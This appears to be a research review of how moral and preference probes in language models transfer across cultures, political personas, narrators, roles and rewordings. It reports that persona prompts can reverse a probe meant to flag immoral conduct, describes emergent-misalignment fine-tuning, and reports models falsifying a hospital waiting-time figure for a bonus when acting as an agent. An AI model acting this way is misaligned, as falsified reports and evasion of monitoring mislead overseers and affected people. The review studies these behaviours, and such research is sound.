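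Another experiment by Ramezani and Xu also fits this simpler description. For three models, they trained a different kind of direction, adjusting it until adding it to the activations made the model answer "right" about ethical statements and subtracting it made the model answer "wrong". This direction also correlated with the cultural errors, as measured by negativity bias (−0.637 in the tuned LLaMA-2 13B and −0.712 in the tuned Mistral). Because they trained the direction to produce approving answers, its correlation with approving answers about manners isn't surprising. The link between the ethics direction and the cultural answers may therefore be general approval, similar to the broad good/bad direction that Liga and colleagues found.

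Ramezani and Xu then added the original direction to the activations in the middle layers. This raised the F1 score on the cultural norms in both LLaMA-2 13B and LLaMA-2 7B, by 20% in the 7B model. They take this as evidence that weak alignment with the ethics direction causes some of the errors.

But the intervention made the model more willing to approve of both acceptable and unacceptable norms, as a general push towards "yes" would. Such a push raises F1. Answering "yes" to every NORMAD question would score 0.683, while the base LLaMA-2 7B scored 0.466 without intervention. Even if the 20% improvement means 0.20 on the F1 scale, the model would still score slightly lower than one that approved of everything. Balanced accuracy would show whether the intervention helped the model distinguish acceptable norms from unacceptable ones.

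### When the prompt leaves out the country

A reader could not tell that Sam's quick "Hi" was rude without knowing where it happened. Neither could the models, so some of their errors on NORMAD may reflect missing information more than rigid ethics.

Arif and colleagues tested which countries' norms models follow when a prompt names no country. They wrote 9,261 scenarios about norms in 75 countries and collected free-form advice from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B. Without a country in the prompt, the share of answers that matched the documented norm was 22 to 26 percentage points higher for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States than for the other countries. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points. Adding "the United States" to the prompt also changed the models' activations less than adding any other country did, as if the models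 had already assumed it.

Ramezani and Xu found that acceptable norms from North America, Europe and Central Asia had the highest alignment scores, and those from South Asia, Latin America and Sub-Saharan Africa had the lowest. Norms from high-income countries also scored higher than those from low-income ones. The models may have learned only Western moral standards, or they may be able to apply others but didn't because nothing in the prompt told them to. Repeating the measurement with the country named would distinguish these explanations.

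Their second cultural dataset, CulturalBench, does name the country. One question is whether people in Polish culture smile a lot when they meet. The correct answer is that they nod politely but avoid prolonged eye contact, but the model chose "They smile warmly and maintain eye contact." In the tuned LLaMA-2 13B, the wrong answers the model chose scored about half a standard deviation higher on the ethics direction than the correct answers it passed over. The difference was significant in five of the six tuned models, including this one, but was much smaller in the other four.

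So naming the country doesn't remove the effect. But the Polish example shows that the effect is hard to interpret, because smiling warmly sounds nicer than avoiding eye contact, and a direction for pleasantness would rank the two answers in the same order. Ramezani and Xu leave open whether directions for other concepts would explain the errors better.

### One action under two political prompts

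A model can also adopt another group's norms on request while the case stays the same. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, tested how this affects a moral probe. They trained the probe on matched pairs of uncontroversial first-person actions, such as telling a supervisor about a real illness and lying about one to avoid a shift. They held out 400 of the 8,000 actions for testing. During the probe's training, the model (Llama 3.1 8B) had no instruction about whom to speak for.

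They then told the model to respond as "an American liberal Democrat" or as "an American conservative Republican" and applied the probes unchanged. To make sure that the result did not depend on one method, they built three probes:

- a logistic regression on the whole activation
- a logistic regression on eight features from a sparse autoencoder
- a classifier made from the model's activations for chosen words, such as "virtuous" and "wicked".

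All three classified about 99% of the held-out ordinary actions correctly without a political prompt, and their accuracy stayed high when the prompt included a political viewpoint. By the usual standard, this is nearly perfect transfer between viewpoints.

The next test used 300 contested actions on 30 topics, including abortion, gun ownership and labor unions. Liberals would probably endorse half of these stances, and conservatives the other half. For the conservative stances, the same probes gave a median probability of "acceptable" between 3% and 21% under the liberal prompt, depending on the probe, and between 67% and 97% under the conservative prompt.

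For the liberal stances, the probes gave high probabilities of "acceptable" even without a political prompt, so the liberal prompt could hardly raise them. The conservative prompt lowered them. Kozlowski and colleagues found similar differences with probes for true and false statements, and repeated the tests on seven more models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The prompt had almost no effect in the early layers, and its effect appeared around 40% to 50% of the way through the layers.

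### Did the probe fail, or did it follow the viewpoint?

Kozlowski and colleagues treat the result as a warning about monitoring. If a company used such a probe to flag immoral conduct, a one-sentence change to the prompt would reverse the probe's output for the same action. The probe learned to detect acceptability under the model's default viewpoint, and in their interpretation it no longer measures the same thing when that viewpoint changes.

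It's also possible that the transfer worked and the probe learned a direction for whatever the current viewpoint endorses. Its readings should then differ between liberal and conservative viewpoints.

Accuracy can't settle this, because it depends on which labels are used. Suppose a probe classifies all 150 conservative stances as unacceptable under the liberal prompt and acceptable under the conservative one. If each action has the same label under both prompts, the probe is right once per action and scores 50%. If the labels change with the viewpoint, it scores 100%. Kozlowski and colleagues used labels that record which side would probably endorse an action, as predicted by the language model GPT-5-mini, not whether the action is acceptable.

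Several of their results support the second reading. The ordinary actions stayed on the correct side, so the direction kept its meaning. The conservative prompt also moved liberal and conservative stances opposite ways, which rules out a uniform shift that only misplaced the cutoff.

The probes' readings also resembled the model's answers, even where the model did not fully adopt the assigned viewpoint. Llama rarely denied climate change when told to answer as a conservative, and the truth probes likewise classified many conservative claims as untrue under that prompt. A probe that only detected whether a claim fitted the assigned party would have classified them as true.

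The main reason for doubt is that the prompts changed much more than moral judgments. Kozlowski and colleagues placed 9,493 common words on a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis. Without a political prompt, a word's positions on the two axes were unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). Under the liberal prompt, words that leaned liberal also leaned good (0.75), and under the conservative prompt, words that leaned conservative also leaned good (0.79). A moral probe could therefore be measuring how conservative an action sounds, with the prompt determining whether that counts as good. Tests would be more informative if they included actions that sound partisan but that the party's own supporters would condemn, such as a Republican official embezzling donations to a gun-rights group.

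### A test that can separate the two readings

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a forum report on a different kind of preference, suggests a better test. The test is meant to distinguish a probe that detects how much a model favors something from one that detects a description that happens to go with it. For example, a model may prefer mathematical tasks, so a probe that only detects mathematics would predict many of its choices. The report proposes changing what the model favors while keeping the task the same. The evaluative probe's reading should follow the change, while the descriptive probe should start to make errors.

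Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, the full paper on the same project, carried this out on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They repeatedly offered a model two tasks and let it choose one to complete. From the choices they gave each task a utility μ, such that

P(model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

If two tasks have utilities of 1.0 and 0.2, the model chooses the first about 79% of the time. A linear probe was trained to predict a task's utility from the activation at the end of its prompt. On new tasks, its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured utilities in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

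Next they added statements such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" to the prompt. For tasks about the subject of the statement, changes in the probe's score had a correlation of about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. A probe might achieve this by matching the word "cheese" in the prompt and the task, so they also tested conflicting preferences. For example, the prompt expressed a love of mathematics and a dislike of cheese, and the task was a mathematical problem about cheese. The correlation in these cases was still 0.88.

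To show that the text alone could not produce the effect, they also trained a second probe on the output of a separate text-embedding model, which represents the content of a conversation but doesn't choose tasks. Both probes scored responses to 500 harmful requests and to harmless requests on the same topics. With Gemma's ordinary assistant character, both scored responses to the harmless requests higher. When the prompt gave Gemma an evil character, the probe on Gemma's activations scored responses to the harmful requests higher, but the text-based probe did not.

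| | Harmful minus harmless, assistant | Harmful minus harmless, evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on text embeddings | −3.23 | −1.01 |

This is good evidence that the probe followed a change in what Gemma favored, but the reversal occurred only when the researchers read the activations at the end of a response they had written for the model. At the end of the user's request in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the difference shrank without changing sign.

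The results for politics are also mixed. Democratic and Republican prompts similar to those of Kozlowski and colleagues reversed the preference probe's rating of partisan claims in Qwen. In Gemma, the prompts only weakened the difference, and unevenly. Without a political prompt, the text-based probe separated the two sides' claims about as well as the preference probe did, so political content is probably easy to detect from the words alone.

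A preference probe also does not predict every character's preferences. The forum report gives a correlation of −0.16 between the assistant-trained probe's predictions and a sadist's preferences, while the paper gives 0.243 for an evil character with the same name. When Gilg and colleagues used a version of Qwen that was fine-tuned, rather than prompted, to be a sadist, transfer was close to zero in both directions.

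### Values or the expected answer

A third possible reading of the political result is that the probe detects which answer the situation calls for, whether or not anyone in the conversation values it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained an "ethics" direction on yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. After a few examples, the direction ranked the unethical answers above the ethical ones.

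An "opposite day" prompt changes what the model should say without giving it new values, so this direction was at least partly tracking the expected answer. The political probes could be doing the same, because a conservative prompt changes both the values and the expected answer.

Lampinen and colleagues also devised a control, but used it only for factual questions. They trained a new direction on ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions together, so that it had to rank true answers above false ones under both instructions. It did, but its rankings still changed in longer role-plays. In a conversation where the model claimed to be conscious, basic science questions kept roughly their old positions, while questions about its consciousness reversed. The political probes showed a similar split between ordinary and contested actions. A useful next test would be to train these probes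 on opposite-day versions of the ordinary actions too, and check whether the contested actions still reverse.

### Running the test on a moral probe

These controls fit together into one experiment for right-versus-wrong probes. For each action, record the probe's score and the model's own verdict under both viewpoints, then compare the changes:

Δscore = score under viewpoint 2 − score under viewpoint 1

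Δverdict = log odds of "acceptable" under viewpoint 2 − log odds under viewpoint 1

The possible explanations then make different predictions.

| Explanation | Contested actions, new viewpoint | Ordinary actions, opposite day |
|---|---|---|
| The probe measures one fixed standard | Δscore near zero | No reversal |
| It follows the adopted values | Δscore matches Δverdict | No reversal |
| It detects the expected answer | Δscore matches Δverdict | Reversal |
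| It no longer works | Δscore is unrelated to Δverdict | No clear prediction |

The comparison should include a text-based probe given the same prompts, because a match between Δscore and Δverdict means little if word content can reproduce it. It should also be made case by case, because Kozlowski and colleagues' results show only that the probes and the model's answers shift in the same direction on average.

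Naming a country in the prompt is the cultural equivalent of introducing a new viewpoint. If an ethics direction trained on Western judgments tracks the values the model is currently applying, the alignment scores of Lebanese norms should rise when the prompt mentions Lebanon, at least for the norms the model then accepts. If the scores don't change while the model's answers improve, Ramezani and Xu's account of a fixed Western standard becomes more convincing.

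Stating the local norm in the prompt as well makes the test much easier to pass for the wrong reason, because a probe that followed the stated norm would show only that the model had accepted a claim in its prompt. When Arif and colleagues gave models just a country's name, the models chose the option that matched the country's real norm 76% to 87% of the time. This fell to 29% to 44% when the prompt also stated a norm that was false for that country.

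The model may also still have the correct norm available after reading a false one. Arif and colleagues blocked later tokens from drawing on the part of the prompt that stated the false norm. Among cases where the model had given the right advice from the country alone, this restored that advice 89% of the time for Llama and 86% for Gemma. A probe read after the false norm might therefore miss the model's information about the country, so it is safer to take readings with only the country named and to use the stated norm as a separate condition.

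None of this replaces a transfer matrix between cultures, which would need probes trained on each culture's own moral judgments. Ramezani and Xu could not build them because they lacked suitable datasets from outside the English-speaking world. Without such probes, it is hard to tell whether a direction trained on Western moral judgments fits other cultures' norms worse than one trained on, for example, Indian judgments would fit American norms.

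## Transfer between first-person, third-person and reworded cases

A model's verdict can change even when the conduct, norms and language stay the same. This can happen when the story has a different narrator, when the model has to choose an act instead of judging one, or when the event is described in different words. Studies use terms such as "perspective" and "framing" for all of these changes, and sometimes for two at once, so applying each change to the same event helps to distinguish them.

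### One lie in four forms

| Form | Example | Question for a probe trained on the starting version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | Dana told her manager that she had checked the fire exits. She hadn't. Was this acceptable? | – |
| New narrator | I told my manager that I had checked the fire exits. I hadn't. Was this acceptable? | Does it still work when the wrongdoer is the speaker? |
| New role | You are Dana. Your manager asks whether you have checked the fire exits. You haven't. Do you say (A) "Yes, I've checked them" or (B) "No, not yet"? | Does it rank the model's own options as it ranks other people's deeds? |
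| New wording | Asked about the fire exits, Dana claimed to have inspected them, which was false. Was this acceptable? | Does it still work when only the phrasing changes? |

Each form also needs an honest counterpart, in which Dana admits that she hasn't checked, to give the probe two classes to separate.

Changing the narrator is easy to confuse with changing the model's role because both can remove the third person. In a prompt written with "I", the speaker is normally the user, and the model is still judging someone else. Only the "You are Dana" version makes the model the actor. A second-person story about a finished deed ("You told your manager...") followed by "Was this acceptable?" is a useful control because it changes the form of address but not the role.

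In the role version, nobody has lied yet, so there is no act to label. Researchers can instead label the options, read the activation at the end of each one, and check whether the probe scores the honest answer higher. They should vary the order of the options, because the activation for the later option also reflects the earlier one.

A rewording has to keep the facts. "Dana, who didn't want to alarm anyone, assured her manager that the exits were fine" adds a kind motive. A reader could reasonably judge this version more mildly, so a probe that gives it a higher score may be correct.

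Some of the transfer tests in earlier sections included an unintended change of narrator. The commonsense items in ETHICS are in the first person, while virtue items such as the one about Mike's lottery win are in the third. Ramezani and Xu trained on first-person ETHICS items and tested on third-person stories about Emily and Sam. That change could account for some of the differences they attributed to culture.

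### The nearest existing probe test

No published study appears to have trained a moral probe on one narrator or role and applied it unchanged to another. The closest test compares what a model does with how it describes itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six narrow kinds of bad output, such as insecure code and risky financial advice. Such training can also make a model harmful on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment.

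They then trained two probes on each model. One separated the model's harmful answers from its harmless ones, and the other separated self-assessments in which the model called itself misaligned from those in which it called itself aligned. Each worked on its own task, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.95 for harmful answers and above 0.9 for self-assessment from layer 8 onward. But neither reliably predicted the other's labels, and the two probes' directions had a cosine similarity near zero in every model. Each probe did transfer between models fine-tuned on different data, so the failure was specific to the change of task.

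This is weak evidence about moral judgment, because "I am misaligned" is a claim about character rather than a verdict on an act. The probes also used activations averaged over the model's answer, so the self-assessment probe could detect the rating the model had just written, while the harm probe was applied to free-form advice. This difference in format alone could produce unrelated directions. Weckauff and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

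### The missing experiment

A proper test would start with a few hundred events, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable version. The researcher would write every event as a story in the first, second and third person, each with a question asking for a judgment, and also as a second-person choice. The researcher would then add at least one neutral paraphrase of each text. As with matched pairs, all versions of an event should go together in either the training set or the test set.

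The probe would be trained on the third-person stories and tested on each of the other forms, alongside a probe trained on that form for comparison. AUROC matters more than accuracy here, since switching from "Dana" to "you" could easily shift all the scores together.

Much of the material for a probe test already exists. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used 248 scenarios that Claude and GPT had written in matched judge and agent versions, with the same facts in the same order, similar lengths and shuffled answer letters. The study measured only behavior, and what the model's choice depends on internally remains untested. A probe test would need one more version of the scenarios, because the judge prompts are all in the third person and the agent prompts are all in the second, so the form of address and the role always change together. A version that tells the "You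 are Dana" story and then asks "Which option is right?" would separate the two.

If the transferred probe scores the honest option higher in both roles but the model still chooses to lie, the moral information is still present after the change of role and something else determined the choice. If the transferred probe fails to rank the options correctly but a probe trained on the agent version succeeds, the model probably uses different directions for the two roles. If both probes fail, the model may not encode the information linearly at that position in the prompt.

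With 248 pairs, a probe that guesses at random would usually rank between 44% and 56% of them correctly, so the whole set is large enough to detect moderate transfer. Reblitz-Richardson found only about 24 cases where the main model contradicts itself, too few to support a separate conclusion about them.

### What a new narrator does to verdicts

Behavioral studies give some reason to expect that probes will transfer poorly between first-person and third-person cases. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examines how models interpret ambiguous social situations, such as a student puzzling over a teacher's behavior. It reports that the models sided with the narrator's reading in 13 of 36 first-person accounts (36%) and 7 of 36 third-person ones (19%), and reversed that reading in 8% and 17% respectively. The pattern looks like politeness towards the person asking, but with so few responses the difference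 in siding with the narrator is not statistically significant.

*Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) found that reading a first-person narrative shifted models' later moral decisions more than reading a third-person one did.

Models do not always side with a first-person narrator. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, gave four models 131 Reddit stories about relationships on which human opinion was evenly split. On a scale where 1 blames the author, 3 is neutral and 5 blames the others, GPT-4o averaged 2.86. Two of the other three models also leaned towards blaming the author. The study did not test third-person versions, so the models may have been generally strict about whatever the author did rather than responding to the word "I".

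The strongest result on the effect of the narrator comes from a study of framing, *Decoded but Unused* (2026). Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz wrote sympathetic and condemning versions of 100 events from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. The sympathetic version usually made the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B more likely to call the conduct justified. It made the model less likely to do so for 17 events, and in 15 of those it was a first-person account by the wrongdoer, such as an abusive parent or a war criminal. The average shift was +12.18 in log odds over all 100 events and +15.22 without those 15, which implies an average of about −5 for the 15.

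Konrad and colleagues conclude that the model responds more to the deed than to the narrator's attitude. An equally simple explanation is that the model may be responding to confessions in the wrongdoer's own account. In one of the sympathetic versions, the narrator says "I will bear this sin", asking for understanding but also admitting the wrong. Comparing versions that differ only in their pronouns would test this explanation.

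Automatic rewriting rarely changes only the narrator. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for a model to turn first-person dilemmas into third-person ones by using neutral language, calling the poster "the main person" and removing all references to Reddit. These are sensible for a behavioral test, but they change the tone and the apparent source as well as the narrator. A probe that failed on the rewritten cases could have depended on any of the three. For short items, replacing the pronouns by rule is safer.

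### Judging an act and choosing one

Reblitz-Richardson mainly asked whether models do what they say is right. In one scenario, Dana records waiting times at a hospital. The true average is 38 minutes, but the hospital gets a bonus for an average below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. Dana can enter the true figure, enter 29 minutes or ask for an extension. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently favored the true figure when judging the options, but when acting as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

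Each scenario also has a twin without the incentive, because a model's answers might change with the role even when there is nothing to gain. Let p be the probability of the option that breaks the norm. The extra gap that the pressure causes is

E = (p_act − p_judge) − (p_act,twin − p_judge,twin)

In the scenarios selected for OLMo-3, the four probabilities were 0.44, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.16. The gap between acting and judging was therefore 0.18 with the incentive and 0.12 without it. E, calculated from the unrounded probabilities, was 0.054.

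By majority vote, the model took the action it had judged wrong in 19% of these scenarios, the study's "one in five". Reblitz-Richardson selected the scenarios partly for how the model acted, so this rate doesn't apply to scenarios in general. The same contradiction appeared in 10% of the twins. The paired difference was 10 percentage points (interval 0 to 19), so the majority vote alone barely establishes an effect of pressure. The probabilities are clearer evidence of the effect (interval 0.021 to 0.086).

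Much of the remaining gap may come from the difference in answer format. The judge wrote out its reasoning before answering, while the agent had to reply with a single letter. Reblitz-Richardson therefore repeated the comparison with letter-only answers in both roles, on 586 scenarios and variants selected without using any model's behavior.

| Model | Extra gap under pressure (E) | 95% interval |
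|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.028 | 0.020 to 0.036 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.018 | 0.008 to 0.029 |
| Tulu 3 (8B) | 0.001 | −0.007 to 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | −0.001 | −0.011 to 0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.008 | −0.023 to 0.009 |

These averages are small, and three models show no detectable effect. The test could detect a large effect, since an explicit order to break the norm shifted every model by at least 0.50. The comparison between Llama and Tulu 3 is the most informative because both start from the same pretrained weights, including any moral directions that pretraining produced. Only Meta's later training led to a model with the gap. A role-transfer result for one instruction-tuned model may therefore not hold for another built on the same base.

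Reasoning before acting narrowed the gap. OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 were less likely to break the norm after thinking about what was at stake than after restating the situation at similar length. But in nearly all the original scenarios, following the norm was also the less harmful choice. Reblitz-Richardson built 264 more scenarios in which obeying a written approval rule lets an absent person come to harm. Reasoning made the models less likely to break the rule in these scenarios too. GPT-OSS-20B protected the person in 54% of cases without reasoning and 25% with it.

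In the agent version, "right" could simply mean "permitted by the stated rule". A probe trained only on scenarios where rules and harm agree might therefore transfer well between roles while tracking just compliance with the rules. Adding some of the 264 conflicting cases to the target set would reveal this.

The prompt format can also create an apparent difference between roles. A chat model's normal format puts special markers around each turn. In scenarios with no incentive, OLMo-3 leaned towards the violation more as an agent than as a judge when the prompt had these markers (a gap of 0.055), but the gap reversed without them (−0.038). A role-transfer test should therefore use the model's normal chat format for both source and target.

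### An android's choice, told from outside

In *ABHBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested multimodal models on moral choices from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, in which the player controls androids. In one of these choices, an android can obtain information that would help protect people, but only by shooting another android. The researchers posed this choice in five ways, from a short text to the full game chapter. The table gives the percentage of first-person answers in which the model chose to shoot, rounded to the nearest whole number.

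| Model | Text only | With dialogue | With images | With both | Game chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 38 | 7 | 26 | 4 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29 | 20 | 27 | 53 | 17 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 58 | 14 | 41 | 39 | 39 |
| GLM-4.5V | 77 | 27 | 14 | 31 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 23 | under 1 | under 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | under 1 | under 1 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 87 | 64 | 40 | 18 | 0 |

Li and colleagues then rewrote all the prompts in the third person. The shooting rate changed significantly in 13 of the 35 comparisons after correction for multiple testing, so a third-person version can't replace a first-person one. The direction of the change varied between models, so first-person wording doesn't consistently make models more or less likely to shoot.

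The count probably understates how often perspective matters. Eleven of the 35 first-person rates were below 1%, so they could hardly fall. The rewrite also takes the model out of the android's position, so it may change the role as well as the narrator.

Adding context to a nominally unchanged dilemma had a larger effect than one might expect. O3 chose to shoot in 87% of its answers to the short text and in none of its answers to the game chapter. A probe test that compared a brief third-person vignette with a detailed first-person scene could not separate the effect of added context from the effect of changing the narrator.

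### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* varies only the final question. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative, and six models answer one of these questions:

- "Is it right to report it in that situation?"
- "Do people report it in that situation?"
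- "Do you report it in that situation?"

The 1,296 prompts cover assault, fraud and burglary at four levels of severity. All the models nearly always judged reporting the crime to be right, with median rates above 90%. They predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the offender was someone close to them. The models' own stated decisions were closer to their moral judgments than to their predictions about people.

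For example, o3-mini said it was right to report a best friend for burglary, mentioning justice and property rights, but predicted that people wouldn't, because of loyalty.

This seems to conflict with OLMo-3's behavior as Dana, but "Do you report it?" asks for a statement of intent, and the model has no job to lose or figure to enter. Models may give principled answers about themselves and still act differently when a scenario offers them an advantage. The two studies also tested different models.

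These prompts would make a good control for a moral probe. The case of the burgling friend is useful because the two questions have different answers. Reporting the burglary is equally right whichever question comes last, so a probe trained on the "right" version should give about the same reading for the "people" version. If the reading flips with the model's expected "no", the probe has learned to detect the answer the model is about to give.

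### Rewording the same event

Probes have been tested directly on reworded cases, with mixed results. The EPFL probes' predictions on original and paraphrased items correlated only weakly. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for moral probes trained on pairs that share the same morally loaded verb and differ only in its context. The probe scored 0.85 on sentence constructions left out of training. Predicting the labels from single words scored only 0.63, so the probe had to combine words to some extent. The study left paraphrases for future work.

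Switching from plain statements to short narratives is a bigger change, and it left Reblitz-Richardson's authority and loyalty probes with badly placed cutoffs. The care and fairness probes still classified narratives well. The larger model was less accurate, at 54.0% for OLMo-2 7B against 61.3% for the 1B model.

Any such test also has to allow for changes in the model's own verdicts. In *Principled Under Pressure*, paraphrasing a scenario changed which option OLMo-3 chose as right 30% of the time, and changed whether the chosen option broke the norm 20% of the time. If the labels come from the model's verdicts rather than from people, a probe that perfectly predicts the original verdicts and makes the same predictions after paraphrasing could score only about 80% on the new verdicts.

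Konrad and colleagues studied what happens inside a model when reframing an event changes the model's verdict. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B. For each event, they measured how much more the model leaned towards "Yes, justified" after a sympathetic version than after a condemning one. They also trained a probe to tell sympathetic from condemning texts, holding out all versions of one event at a time.

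| Measure | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Framing probe's best accuracy | 92% | 97% |
| Average shift towards "Yes" | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Alignment of framing and verdict at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The last row is the cosine similarity between two directions:

ρ = cos(h̄_sympathetic − h̄_condemning, w_yes − w_no)

The framing direction is the difference between the average activations for the two framings. The verdict direction is the difference between the output weights for "Yes" and "No", so moving along it raises "Yes" relative to "No". Both models contain the framing information, but the framing direction points noticeably towards a verdict only in the tuned model.

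Interventions suggest that the tuned model uses this information. Replacing the output of ten attention heads with its average reduced the shift in verdicts by 59%, while doing the same to ten random heads had almost no effect. The framing direction was nearly unrelated to the verdict direction when the texts were cheerful or gloomy descriptions of food, music and weather, so it isn't just sentiment. But it also aligned with answer pairs such as "true" and "false", which suggests that the output side represents general approval.

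There are two reasons for caution. First, a base model may not treat the prompt as a question, in which case its flat response is weak evidence of how it judges. Checking that it answers "Yes" to plainly good deeds and "No" to plainly bad ones would address this. Second, the framings differ in more than wording. In one event, the attacker narrates the sympathetic version, a refugee boy caught in the attack narrates the condemning one, and the two report different facts. A control on ten events matched style, length and emotional vocabulary and still produced a shift of +10.78, so those features can't explain the result, but the narrator and the choice of facts might.

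Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, propose the broader hypothesis that a prompt's surface vocabulary sets a frame by determining which features dominate, and that the model then works out its answer within that frame. To explore this, they used a tool from Transluce, an AI research organization, that lists the neurons most active on a prompt and describes what each responds to.

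Neurons with ethics-related descriptions made up about 5% of the lists of top neurons for all kinds of prompts, but their rank varied more. The highest-ranked ethics neuron was typically third in trolley problems, where sacrificing one person saves five, and ninth in other dilemmas and role-plays. Some of the top neurons had descriptions that matched the setting instead, such as the mechanism for diverting the trolley.

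This fits the hypothesis, but a prompt about a lever would activate lever-related neurons in any model that understands it. The study used 54 prompts, with one answer to each and no intervention, so it can't show that those neurons affect the verdict, as Dasdan and colleagues acknowledge. They also compared 15 prompts that vary the mechanism with 16 that vary the people's identities, and found no difference in how highly ethics neurons ranked. The 15 mechanism prompts could serve as reworded cases for a probe, once people have confirmed that the new mechanism doesn't change what is right.

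### From different answers to different directions

A model can act against its own judgment even if it uses the same moral direction for judging and acting. Suppose the log odds of choosing honesty are 2m − g, where m is the difference between the honest and dishonest options' scores along that direction and g is the pull of the incentive. With m = 1, a judge with nothing to gain (g = 0) picks the honest option 88% of the time, while an agent with g = 3 picks it 27% of the time. A probe would transfer perfectly between the two cases because the moral score is the same in both. Reblitz-Richardson similarly suggests that the incentive gives the agent a goal that the judge only reads about.

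Matching answers also don't show whether two directions are similar. All six models that Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned behaved harmfully. Three of them picked the description of a misaligned AI as their own in 96% to 100% of trials, while the other three always picked the aligned description. The directions for behavior and self-assessment were nearly at right angles in both groups, so unrelated directions can't by themselves explain why only some of the models described themselves wrongly.

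A model's behavior can show whether one form of a case can replace another for a practical purpose. Researchers who want to know how a model acts shouldn't rely on its third-person verdicts, and those who use its answers as probe labels need to collect them separately for each form. Behavior also helps identify cases where the model's internals are worth examining, such as those where its judgment and action differ.

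High probe accuracy doesn't show that a model's behavior depends on what the probe detects. Reblitz-Richardson's earlier study, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), reports that a probe for moral content was 100% accurate at every stage of training. But the direction that controls refusals had a cosine of only 0.155 with its weak precursor from pretraining, so the model could represent moral content long before it had its final mechanism for refusing. Similarly, framing was about as well aligned with the verdict in Llama-3.1-8B as in Gemma-3-4B (0.25 and 0.31), but it shifted Llama's verdicts less than a third as much.

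Steering can test the connection between roles more directly. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) reports that an actor's past good or bad conduct affects models' choices even when it is irrelevant to the decision. It also reports that adding or subtracting a direction derived from descriptions of that conduct shifts the choices both ways. A similar test for roles would derive a direction from third-person verdicts and add it while the model acts as Dana. If this made the model enter the true waiting time more often, and adding a direction for general approval or a random one did not, it would be good evidence that judging and acting share a moral direction.

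## What transfer and its failure say about coherence

Coherence, in the narrow sense that a transfer test can address, means that a model's different kinds of moral judgments share structure and fit together. They share structure if some part of the computation is the same when the model judges a broken promise and a rigged election. They fit together if different verdicts reflect relevant differences between the cases. For example, if a model condemns a manager's lie but excuses the same lie from an employee, some difference between the two situations must justify this for the judgments to fit together. A coherent model can still be wrong or act against its own judgment.

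The alternative is a model that has learned many norms case by case. It might have learned that people should return lost wallets and shouldn't read each other's diaries, along with thousands of similar facts, without learning anything that extends to cases unlike those in its training texts. Its answers to familiar questions would still look fine. Xu and colleagues point out that a model with organized ethical representations might fail in ways people can predict and diagnose, while one that has only memorized which acts are acceptable could fail silently.

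### Do models generalize only by resemblance?

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue for a version of this worry in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, where they say that fine-tuned models extend moral judgments mainly to new cases that resemble ones they have already seen. Language models learn what words mean from the contexts in which they occur, but the moral point of a situation often isn't in the words that describe it. In one of their datasets, kicking a child out of his own birthday party and not telling one's mother about smoking weed both come under the category of authority, although they have almost nothing else in common.

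They first trained BERT to name the moral foundation behind a situation and, for comparison, to tell whether a text's sentiment is positive or negative. With 7,500 training cases, BERT did much better on the moral cases it had seen than on new ones. They then reduced the moral task to two labels and increased the training set in steps from 1,000 to 210,000 cases. Accuracy on new texts approached 100% for sentiment, but it did not improve on one moral dataset and barely improved on the other.

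This fits their argument, but noisy labels would also produce a plateau. People could reasonably disagree about whether hiding a weed habit from one's mother is a matter of authority, and no amount of training data lets a model predict labels that are partly arbitrary.

Their main experiment used Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, which they fine-tuned to produce a judgment, such as "You should", or a rule of thumb for each situation. For every test case they drew a sample of training cases and gave each one a score:

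S = cos(h_train, h_test) × P(judgment_train | situation_train)

The first factor is the cosine similarity between the activations for the two situations, and the second measures how well the model has learned the training case. In 91% to 99.8% of test cases, depending on the model and task, judgments from the higher-scoring half of the sample were also more probable, on average, as answers to the test situation than those from the other half.

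The result is weaker than these percentages suggest. A common judgment like "You should" is probable for its own situation and most others, so it raises both quantities whether or not the two situations are alike. The activations also come from layer 15 onward, where two situations could be close because the model represents them as morally similar. A model that had learned a general principle could therefore pass this test as easily as one that relied on wording.

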